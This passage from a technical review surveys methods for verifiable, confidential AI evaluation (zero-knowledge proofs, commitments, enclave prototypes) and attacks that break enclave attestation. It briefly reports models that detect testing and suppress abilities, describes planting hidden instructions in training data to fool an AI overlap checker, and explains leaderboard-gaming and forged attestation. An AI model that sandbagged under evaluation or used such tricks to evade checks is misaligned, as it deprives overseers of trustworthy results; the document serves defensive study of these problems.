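*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied such proofs to model evaluation, with private weights and a public test. The developer makes a proof for each answer and bundles the proofs with the fingerprint of the weights. Anyone can then check the bundle and calculate the score. But the bundle contains all the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. The developer can add another proof that reveals only the score, but then outsiders can't look for other problems, such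 as a face recognition model working much better on white men than on other people.

The proofs were slow to make. Proving one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes), and the key file for making the proofs took up 219 GB. At that speed, one machine would need 32 days to prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. Checking a proof took less than 3 seconds.

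ZKAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, also covers training. The developer commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the result with a proof. For MobileNet v2, an image model with about 3.5 million parameters, proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. An audit that checked about 1,000 flower pictures for similarity to a copyright holder's work cost $108. Another, which tested how changes to a film recommender would affect its results, cost $8,456 because it required proving two training runs.

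An auditor could adapt the copyright audit to prove that a test didn't leak, by checking whether anything in the committed training data resembles a test question. But the developer computes the result, so the auditor would have to hand over the questions first. Bucknall and colleagues criticize both systems for assuming that the developer sees the whole test. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect data manipulated before the developer committed to it.

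Proofs have since become fast enough for large models. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick on one H100 GPU. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. FlashProve hides the weights and takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

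At 1,024 tokens per question, making the proofs for the 1,000 multiple-choice questions would now take 2.6 hours on one GPU. Checking them would take longer, at about 17 seconds per proof.

Longer answers are harder to prove. Solberg points out that a FlashProve proof covers only one output token by default. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard, and FlashProve can't confirm that the server followed its rule for choosing tokens at random. Sable, Solberg's own system, proves complete replies, including the random choices. Proving 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model takes 92.5 seconds and costs about 6 cents. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models.

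FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. Pogorelec notes that the developers don't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs, so someone still has to compare the three by hand.

Both systems prove how a modified copy of the model behaves. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can change with the hardware, the software and how the server groups requests. Both systems replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. On ordinary text, Sable's copy matched the original's next token at 86.3% of positions. On two standard tests, its copies of the newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. An evaluator might accept that difference, but the proof would apply to what customers get only if the developer served them the copy.

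*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) keeps the original arithmetic and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the computation, checking that each is within rounding error. If a developer fakes a fraction σ of the work, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. For σ = 0.5, Song uses 105 checks in each of three categories. It uses this many because a hash of the developer's own data selects the pieces, so a cheating developer could keep trying in private until it got a selection that missed the faked work. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, 105 checks keep the chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰. At this setting, a developer can still skip just under half of the work in every reply and pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth would raise the total from 315 checks to 2,073.

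Other shortcuts give up more secrecy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes opening a few paths through the network, which takes milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the model's weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a check based on secure multi-party computation that is about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof on Llama 2 but gives weaker guarantees. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence people want to recheck later without trusting any hardware. A pre-release capability test fits that description fairly well if the developer may see the questions.

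### Sealed envelopes and spot checks

Evaluators can commit to test items too. The evaluator attaches a long random number to an item, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Nobody can work out the item from the hash. To open the commitment, the evaluator reveals the item and the random number. The evaluator can't swap in a different item because it wouldn't match the published hash.

Rajore and colleagues use commitments to let an auditor check the quality of a private test without reading all of it. The evaluator commits to all 1,000 items, and then the auditor picks 100 at random. The evaluator opens the commitments to those 100, and the auditor checks the items. If fewer than 95% of the test items are good, the probability that all 100 pass is below 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Without the commitments, a dishonest evaluator could wait to learn which items the auditor had picked and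 then write good questions for them.

If many of a test's problems have errors, even a small random sample will probably include some of them. Epoch AI eventually reported errors in 42% of its FrontierMath problems. An auditor who had drawn ten problems at random would have had only a 0.4% chance (0.58¹⁰) of drawing no flawed ones. But the auditor would still have had to recognise the errors, which is difficult in research-level mathematics.

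The 0.6% is the chance that a bad test passes, not the chance that a test that passed is bad, which also depends on how common bad tests are. The rule is also strict, since a test with only 1% flawed items fails it 63% of the time. Counting the flaws in the sample and estimating the error rate would be more informative. The auditor judges items one by one and may miss faults in the test as a whole, such as the omission of an important topic. The auditor also learns a tenth of the test, and every further auditor who wants a new sample learns another tenth.

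An evaluator could still pass the audit with a good set of questions and then test the model on a bad set. To prevent this, the developer has to receive the same commitments as the auditor, and the evaluator has to prove that the test uses the committed questions. In multi-party computation, this requires a zero-knowledge proof. In a secure enclave, the software can open the commitments itself, check the questions against the published hashes and run the test on them.

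Paul Bricman proposed another use of hashing in *Hashmarks* (2023), for tests on subjects such as bioterrorism. The evaluator publishes the questions but only hashes of the correct answers. Developers can score their own models by hashing their answers and comparing the results with the published hashes. People who read the test don't learn the dangerous answers.

This works only for answers that match exactly, so a model can't get credit for a correct explanation in its own words. People can also hash their guesses and check for a match. A multiple-choice question with four options takes at most four attempts, and a four-digit number takes at most 10,000. Bricman considers attacks of this kind and uses a deliberately slow hash to hinder them. But even at one second per guess, trying every four-digit number would take less than three hours. A capable model could narrow down the candidates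 and use the hash to find the right one, so the benchmark might help people find the answers it was meant to hide from them. Once a developer has worked out the answers, it can train on them, since the questions are public.

### An AI model as the go-between

Cryptographic protocols need an exact function to compute, so they can't judge something as loosely defined as whether a set of test questions is good. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible with Cryptography*, propose that an AI model could act as a trusted third party. Both sides give the model their secrets, and it answers a question they have agreed on. The system then erases what the model saw, whereas a human expert who promised to keep the test questions secret would still remember them.

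Such a model could report whether any of an evaluator's 1,000 questions appear in a developer's training data in reworded or translated form. Neither side would have to show its material to the other. Shumailov and colleagues want the model to keep no memory between jobs, with strict controls on what goes in and out.

One objection is that whether the inputs are forgotten depends on the machine running the model. The model can't stop its operator from recording them, so the arrangement still needs a secure enclave or something equivalent, with all its weaknesses.

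The model that checks for overlap may also be easy to fool. A developer could hide instructions in its training data telling the model to report no overlap. Both sides need to know which model they are trusting, and if that model's weights are public, the developer can test the instructions on its own copy until they work. The parties could choose among several models at random at the last moment, so the developer would need instructions that fool all of them.

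A language model's judgement can also be wrong even when nobody cheats, and nobody can calculate the chance of that, as Solberg can for a false proof being accepted. If the developer disputes a finding of overlap, the evaluator can't inspect the evidence without seeing the training data.

A written answer could also leak part of a secret. If the software allows only "yes" or "no", each run is guaranteed to reveal at most one bit, whatever happens inside the machine. But 1,000 runs can reveal up to 1,000 bits, and a disputed answer is likely to lead to more runs. For now, the idea seems best suited to questions that no formal method can handle and for which a wrong answer does limited damage.

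### What the score gives away

Even a perfect protocol reveals its result, and a developer who gets many results can learn a lot about a hidden test.

Suppose the test has 1,000 yes/no questions. The developer fills in 100 answer sheets by tossing coins and gets a score for each. The scores scatter around 50%, typically by about 1.6 points. The developer keeps the sheets that scored above 50% and reverses every answer on the others. The average sheet is now right 51.3% of the time. Finally, the developer answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 sheets, which multiplies the small edge by about eight. With k sheets and n questions, the expected accuracy is approximately

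1/2 + √(k/n)/π,

or 60% in this case. A model that knows nothing would score six standard errors above chance. It would get 50% on fresh questions. Simply announcing the best of the 100 sheets would give about 54%, so combining the sheets is much more effective than picking one.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack on machine learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). Hiding the questions doesn't prevent it. A developer who never sees a question could submit 100 programs, each of which uses a different hash of the question's text to choose its answer, so that the answers are effectively coin tosses. The final program computes all 100 hashes and takes the vote.

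Developers can also do a milder version of this by accident if they try 100 changes to a model and keep the ones that raise its score. The evaluator also has to publish only total scores, because reporting which answers were right would reveal the whole key to a yes/no test after one submission.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives the developer less feedback. The evaluator announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the developer sees the previous best again. With a step of 5 points, the first random sheet would most likely get 50%, and each later sheet would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing that score. The developer can't tell which sheets were slightly better than average, so it doesn't know which ones to reverse. The drawback is that the same step also hides a real improvement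 of 3 points from the developer.

With a suitable step, Blum and Hardt prove that the announced best score stays close to the true accuracy of the best submission. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so allowing many more increases the bound only slightly. But the cube root makes the bound weak for small tests. If the constant is 1, the bound is 23 points for 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, and it falls to 2.6 points only with a million questions. The bound covers the worst possible strategy, and the Ladder does much better against submissions generated by coin tosses.

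*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses an open set of questions alongside the hidden one. Its algorithm compares a submission's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the developer receives the open score, which it could have calculated itself, and learns very little about the hidden set. Otherwise, the developer receives the hidden score with random noise added. The evaluator gives out at most B of these noisy scores.

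For m submissions, keeping every reported score within τ of the truth, with a failure probability of at most β, takes a hidden set of roughly

√B · ln(m/β)/τ²

questions, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. With B = 10, m = 100, τ = 5 points and β = 5%, that is about 9,600 questions, far more than most private tests have. The two sets also have to be equally hard. The algorithm would suit ARC-AGI badly, because its public and semi-private puzzles differ in difficulty and even an honest model could keep exceeding the threshold.

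An evaluator with 1,000 questions is probably better off limiting the number of submissions. If the developer gets three submissions instead of 100, the expected gain from the coin-toss attack falls from 10 points to about 2.

### Tying the score to the deployed model

A proof can establish that a particular model answered 730 of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly, but chemists have to judge whether the questions measure skill at chemistry. South and colleagues accept that a verified result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

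A proven score also doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested. South and colleagues address this by having the developer publish the fingerprint of the model's weights with the score. A customer can later pick any reply and demand a proof that a model with the same fingerprint produced it.

The developer can answer customers immediately and prepare proofs only for the replies that customers challenge, which reduces the computation needed. If a developer secretly sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, the probability that 50 random challenges all miss the substitution is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

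But the fingerprint covers only the weights. A deployed model also has hidden instructions, filters and limits on how long it may reason, and the developer can change any of these without changing the weights. Song's design also commits the developer to the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. Its first version leaves out separate classifiers, each of which would need its own commitment, even though a classifier may determine whether a dangerous request gets an answer.

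## Measured prototypes: how secure enclaves work and what they cost

Secure enclaves are much faster than the cryptographic methods because the model runs as ordinary code on an ordinary processor. Researchers have built several prototypes for AI evaluation. Their overhead ranges from 1% more time to 48 times the price, and most of that difference has little to do with encryption.

### How an enclave proves what it is running

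Suppose the evaluator with the 1,000 chemistry questions and the developer with the closed model agree to run the test in an enclave on a machine rented from a cloud company.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into every processor, as Trask and colleagues explain. The processor derives a private key from these numbers and can sign messages with it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each public key, so outsiders can tell a real chip from a program that imitates one.

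When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key for it and uses that key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts files on disk.

Large models run mainly on GPUs, which are separate chips from the main processor (the CPU). NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a protected mode in which the CPU and GPU encrypt whatever they send each other. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that everything in the GPU's cores and its own memory is still unencrypted. The design assumes that an attacker can tamper with the connections between chips but can't read data inside the GPU. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in enclaves for its customers.

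Encryption alone doesn't tell the evaluator which program is running. It could be one that runs the test and then sends the questions to the developer. So the machine also measures its software as it starts. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system to the evaluation program. A common scheme folds these hashes into one running value,

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(layerᵢ)),

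where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. If somebody changes one line of the operating system, its hash changes, and so does every later value of m.

The enclave then creates another pair of keys, for receiving secrets, and asks the chip for a signed report, called an attestation. The report contains the measurements, the enclave's new public key and a nonce, which is a random number that the evaluator has just made up. The evaluator checks four things:

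1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, so a real chip signed the report.
2. The nonce is the one the evaluator sent, so nobody has replayed an old report.
3. The firmware isn't an outdated version with known flaws.
4. The measurements match the software that the evaluator agreed to.

If the checks pass, the evaluator encrypts the questions with the public key in the report and sends them. Only the enclave has the matching private key. If the report didn't include the public key, the cloud company could show the evaluator a genuine report from one machine and receive the questions on another. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

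A key server can do the developer's checking automatically. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the developer stores encrypted weights and the server releases the decryption key only to an enclave with the right report. A key server from the same cloud company is the most convenient choice, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there could rewrite the release rule and decrypt the weights. A server on the developer's own premises avoids this risk, but the developer then has to write the attestation checks correctly itself. For the models whose theft would be most dangerous, the security guidelines that Pattern Labs and Anthropic follow call for a key that an enclave generates and never releases.

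The fourth check only works if the evaluator knows which measurements to expect, and a hash alone doesn't show what a program does. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. The evaluator can read the source, compile it and compare the hashes. Without a reproducible build, whoever compiled the program could have added something that isn't in the source. Builds are hard to make reproducible in practice. When Trask and colleagues ran their own test on Google's cloud, outsiders couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because private signing keys go into them.

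### What the parties still have to trust

The lowest layers of a CPU's software are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that every customer gets the same firmware, because a cloud company then can't install a special version to spy on one victim. But if the manufacturer's signing keys leaked, an attacker could forge a report that a machine is running software it isn't running. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's GPU protection, describes a proprietary and very complex system that researchers also have trouble inspecting. Other researchers have already found ways around several manufacturers' protections.

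The software inside the enclave can also have flaws. An article in the computing magazine ACM Queue describes the usual trade-off. A small enclave contains little code that could go wrong, but programmers often have to rewrite their software to fit it. A complete virtual machine runs existing software with few changes, but it includes a whole operating system, which adds much more code that could go wrong. The AI prototypes mostly use virtual machines.

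Code is harder to hide than data. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, points out that a processor needs unencrypted code to start. An enclave can start with a small public program that fetches encrypted code later, but then the other party has to accept code it can't read. This is awkward for a developer whose software for running the model reveals the model's architecture.

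Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code. The enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data over a network, so the hidden code can't copy the questions out directly, though it could still leak a little information through the results.

### TRUCE: the same test with and without an enclave

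Rajore and colleagues timed four models under three of the arrangements their TRUCE platform supports. They rented machines from Microsoft's cloud, each with one H100 GPU, 40 CPU cores and 320 GB of memory. They used a single machine for the unprotected and enclave tests, and switched on the GPU's protected mode for the enclave test. For multi-party computation they used two machines, one for the model owner and one for the test owner, linked by a 24-gigabit-per-second connection.

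| Model | Test items | Unprotected (seconds per item) | Enclave (seconds per item) | Multi-party (seconds per item) | Multi-party traffic (whole test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (text) | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 1,442 GB |
| Airavata (text) | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 75,711 GB |
| Llama2-7B (text) | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 198,997 GB |
| VGG16 (images) | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 3,167 GB |

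The enclave added about 1% to Llama2-7B's running time. The whole test would take just under five minutes with or without the enclave, compared with 17.6 hours with multi-party computation. For BERT, a much smaller language model, the enclave added 18%, though that is only a quarter of a millisecond per item.

Network traffic was a large part of why multi-party computation was slow. Llama2-7B needed about 39 GB of traffic per item. Even if the two machines each sent half of this at the same time, the connection was busy for at least 6.4 of the 12.3 seconds spent on each item. Over a 1-gigabit connection, sending the data for the whole test would take at least nine days.

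Rajore and colleagues timed only ten samples of 100 tokens, so the totals for complete tests are multiples of that average. They give no error margins, and a 1% difference could easily be noise. The times also seem to be for reading a short text, because 0.053 seconds is too short for Llama2-7B to write 100 tokens one after another on an H100. Reading is the easy case for an enclave because the GPU can do a lot of arithmetic between exchanges with the CPU.

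### Attestable Audits: a public record of the score

An enclave's signed report can also show people outside the test which model a score belongs to. Zero-knowledge proofs can do the same, but they need much more computation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Cambridge that records the link between score and model in a public log.

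The auditor encrypts the questions and the scoring code and sends them to a new enclave, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It then signs a statement containing the total score, a hash of the model and a hash of the test, adds the statement to the public log and shuts down. The hash of the test commits the auditor to the questions.

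Customers use the model through another enclave. Before answering anything, this enclave hashes the loaded model and stops if the hash doesn't match the log. Every reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. If the model does something the audit should have caught, the customer can take the statement to a regulator.

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where they had to run the model on CPUs. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and rounded its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. The test used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news articles to summarise (XSum) and conversations that include toxic requests (ToxicChat). They compared the enclave with two unprotected CPU machines and a GPU that ran the model at 16 bits.

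| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these prices, a token from the enclave costs about 48 times as much as one from the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give the figure as 21.7 in their text, but that is the ratio between the unprotected four-core CPU and the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave takes about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, which costs about $5.74 at $0.38 an hour.

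The factor of 48 has three parts. Using a CPU instead of a GPU multiplies the price by 21.7. Renting a larger machine doubles it, because the enclave can use only some of the machine's cores. The enclave also slows the model from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second, which adds 11% to the price.

If the model wrote 1,000 tokens for each of the 1,000 chemistry questions, the test would cost $58 in this enclave and take more than six days. The same test would cost $1.20 on the GPU and take 83 minutes. An evaluator could afford the enclave, but six days is slow for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the models that worry evaluators are far larger.

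The differences in accuracy between the three CPU runs could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The GPU's lead is less likely to be chance, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to higher precision and a different input length limit. Part of the enclave's shortfall came from replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Without those, its accuracy was 57.4%.

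The system has an optional step for models that are too big for the enclave. A separate enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues say the developer can then offer customers the large model and cite the audit of the small one as a valid approximation. But the statement doesn't prove that the two perform equally well. If compression weakens the model, a test for dangerous abilities could make the large model look safer than it is.

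Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use, which looks pessimistic next to TRUCE's 1% overhead. They also suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that people can choose which report to believe. But every machine would hold the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any of them could leak both.

### Reading a model's internals inside an enclave

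Both prototypes tested only the model's answers, but some evaluators want to look inside the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a model may detect that it is being tested, sometimes without mentioning this in its written reasoning. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* adds that black-box tests can miss abilities that a model suppresses and dangerous knowledge that its developer has failed to remove. The paper proposes an enclave with a standard interface for internal signals and strict limits on what leaves the machine. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

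Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried this on GLM-5.1, a large open model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight H200 GPUs on Tinfoil's platform. The think tank copied the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, using vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that protection slowed this work by 33–38%.

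The delay comes from how the GPU gets its instructions. Each token requires hundreds of them, sent by the CPU. vLLM, the software that ran the model, normally records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. But vllm-lens inserts small pieces of Python code between the layers, and a replay skips them. The tool therefore has to turn off the recording, so every instruction crosses the encrypted link separately.

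| How the model ran | Without protection | With protection | Added by protection | Added by protection, GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% | 6.7% |
| Without recordings | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% | not reported |
| Without recordings, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% | 33.4% |

The times in seconds appear to come from a second set-up, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't identify. Most of the added time comes from vllm-lens rather than from protection. Even on an unprotected machine, using vllm-lens takes 3.5 times as long as running the model normally. Protection then raises the time from 1.567 to 2.168 seconds. Using both takes 4.9 times as long as using neither, so the 38% figure understates the total delay for an evaluator who needs both.

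The middle row shows the overhead of protection with the recordings turned off, as vllm-lens requires, but without vllm-lens installed. That overhead is already 33%, so the tool's own code adds only a few percentage points. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better version could turn off the recordings only for the layers under study and replay them for the rest, but they haven't built it.

Tinfoil sells the platform, so it has an interest in reporting low overhead. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a page for an event held jointly with Pour Demain, reports 5–7% extra inference time for a 744-billion-parameter model. That agrees with the 6.7% for running GLM-5.1 normally, but it isn't an independent replication. Alejandro Tlaie, who did the research at Pour Demain, moved to OpenMined in September 2026, and OpenMined develops software for evaluations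 in enclaves.

The H200s also left the links between GPUs unencrypted, which Verma and Drean explain is a limitation of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. When a model is spread over eight GPUs, partial results travel over those links in readable form. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts these links.

An evaluator with white-box access may also want to train the model further, for example to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Verma and Drean measured training on eight GPUs. Protected mode reduced the speed of full training by 18% for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on H200s and by 21% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on Blackwell B300s. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, the reductions were 32% and 30%. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination, so the delays take up a larger share of its time.

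### Why the measured costs disagree

Companies that sell or use enclaves have published very different figures for how much an enclave slows down a language model. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that a correctly configured enclave on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs lost only a few percent of its throughput. NVIDIA reports minimal overheads in its own test of Qwen 3.5. But Phala, a company that sells enclave computing, measured losses of 13–22% on a B300 for ordinary models and up to 25% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Verma and Drean measured overheads from 1% to more than 100%.

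Much of the disagreement comes from the software. Verma and Drean found that protected mode doesn't slow arithmetic on the GPU, but it does slow everything that crosses between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU can't read the CPU's protected memory directly, so the data passes through a shared staging area, encrypted at one end and decrypted at the other. On a B300, issuing one instruction takes 26 microseconds instead of 7.4.

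Waiting for data adds to this. After every token, the CPU has to find out which token the GPU picked. Normally it requests a copy of this small piece of data and prepares the next step in the meantime. In protected mode, the request can hold up the CPU until the copy arrives, which leaves the GPU idle. NVIDIA has adapted two programs, TRT-LLM and SGLang, to do this waiting in a separate thread, and the overhead can then fall to about 1%. With vLLM, which hadn't been adapted, Verma and Drean measured an overhead of about 30% when the GPU handled many requests at once and more than 100% when it handled few.

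Protection has a higher percentage overhead on faster GPUs. If it adds 2 milliseconds to a token that takes 20 to generate, the overhead is 10%. On a GPU 2.5 times as fast, the token takes 8 milliseconds, so the same delay is a 25% overhead. Phala found this pattern with vLLM, which lost about 10% of its performance on a slower NVIDIA card and about 26% on a B300.

Even Tinfoil's own figures are hard to reconcile. McCann-Sayles and Verma reported 6.7% for GLM-5.1 with vLLM, and two weeks later Verma and Drean gave 30% as the low end for vLLM. The models were different, and the later figures measure the time between tokens, which the earlier ones may not. Most of Verma and Drean's inference figures also come from a single run, so repeating the tests could change the details.

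The lower figures are more relevant to a test like the chemistry benchmark. Its 1,000 questions don't depend on each other, so the evaluator can run many at once and keep the GPU busy. Even an enclave that doubled the running time would be far faster than multi-party computation.

### What the prototypes haven't tested

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is technically possible and what people have put into practice. The prototypes can do little to close this gap because they used models that anyone can download, so no developer had anything to lose if the enclave leaked, and no company's security staff had to decide whether the attestation was good enough.

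Open models also come with open software, so Pour Demain could use vLLM, whose code anyone can read. A closed model usually depends on private software that its developer has tuned for particular chips. The developer would have to show the evaluator this code, rewrite it with public components, or persuade the evaluator to accept parts of it unseen, as happened when Trask and colleagues tested a Google model. Rewriting the code may change its speed and some of the model's answers.

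An enclave can reveal facts about a closed model even if nobody breaches its security. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may treat the size of the weights as sensitive. An evaluator who knows that the enclave has eight H200s knows that the model fits into 1,128 GB of GPU memory, and the speed of its answers narrows down the size further. The experiment had no reason to disguise the hardware or the speed, because nothing about GLM-5.1 needed to be hidden.

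The largest models may not fit on one machine. Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of models with trillions of parameters to need clusters of protected machines with encrypted connections between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design treats the GPU as a single device and leaves it to others to secure the links between multiple GPUs.

None of the three evaluation prototypes ran a long task in which the model works as an agent, using a web browser, a command line or other tools. Many tests of dangerous abilities now take this form. If the tools run outside the enclave, the model's commands reveal the test to whoever operates the tools, and the weights could leak through the connection. If the tools run inside, the enclave needs much more software, all of which both parties have to check. A test that needs the live internet can't be sealed off.

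Agent tasks are also likely to be slow in an enclave. A single agent works through its steps in order, and Verma and Drean measured the highest overheads in that situation. The agent also builds up a long history, and servers often store the model's processed version of it to avoid recomputing it. Phala found that reloading this stored data took 131% longer in protected mode. Nobody has reported how these delays add up over a task that takes hours.

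Grading is also a problem. Long answers and agent tasks rarely have one correct result that a simple program can match, so evaluators often use a second AI model as the judge. Schnabl and colleagues listed benchmarks that use an AI judge but didn't include one in their test. The judge would have to run in an enclave too, since it reads the secret questions, and the published statement would need to include the judge's hash, because a different judge might give a different score.

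## Security experiments: how well the protections hold

Nobody had a reason to attack the prototypes, but security researchers have attacked the processors they ran on. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of Intel's and AMD's server chips. Some attacks took a few minutes of physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, while others needed no physical access.

### Three attacks on memory

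An enclave keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. The processor encrypts the data before sending it there, so someone who taps the connection should learn nothing. Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 each got past this encryption using an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

Intel's SGX, the oldest of the affected products, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which most of the AI prototypes use. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

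| Attack | Memory | Products | Cost of equipment | Signing keys exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Intel's SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | The Intel key behind SGX and TDX attestation; on AMD, keys of a program inside the enclave |

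The interposer's price comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed both WireTap and TEE.fail. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap took 45 minutes to extract a key. For TEE.fail, the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes. Schneier adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system, which is no obstacle for whoever runs the machine.

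All three attacks rely on the encryption producing the same bytes whenever the processor writes the same data to the same address. An eavesdropper can learn to recognise those bytes without decrypting them. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026) that Intel gave this up to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The higher limit also made room for language models, since even a 300-million-parameter model needs more than 512 MB at 16 bits per weight.

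The stolen Intel key is more damaging than the loss of one machine's data, because an attacker can use it to sign a report about any computer, protected or not. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's checks rated fully up to date. According to the forum post, they forged a report with nonsensical measurements and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A developer with such a key could run the chemistry test on an ordinary server, pass all the evaluator's checks, receive the 1,000 questions in readable form, and make up the score. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they could return incorrect output "while still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

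Chuang and colleagues bypassed GPU protection. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs, then ran the work with no protection. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem, according to CyberInsider.

### How the manufacturers replied

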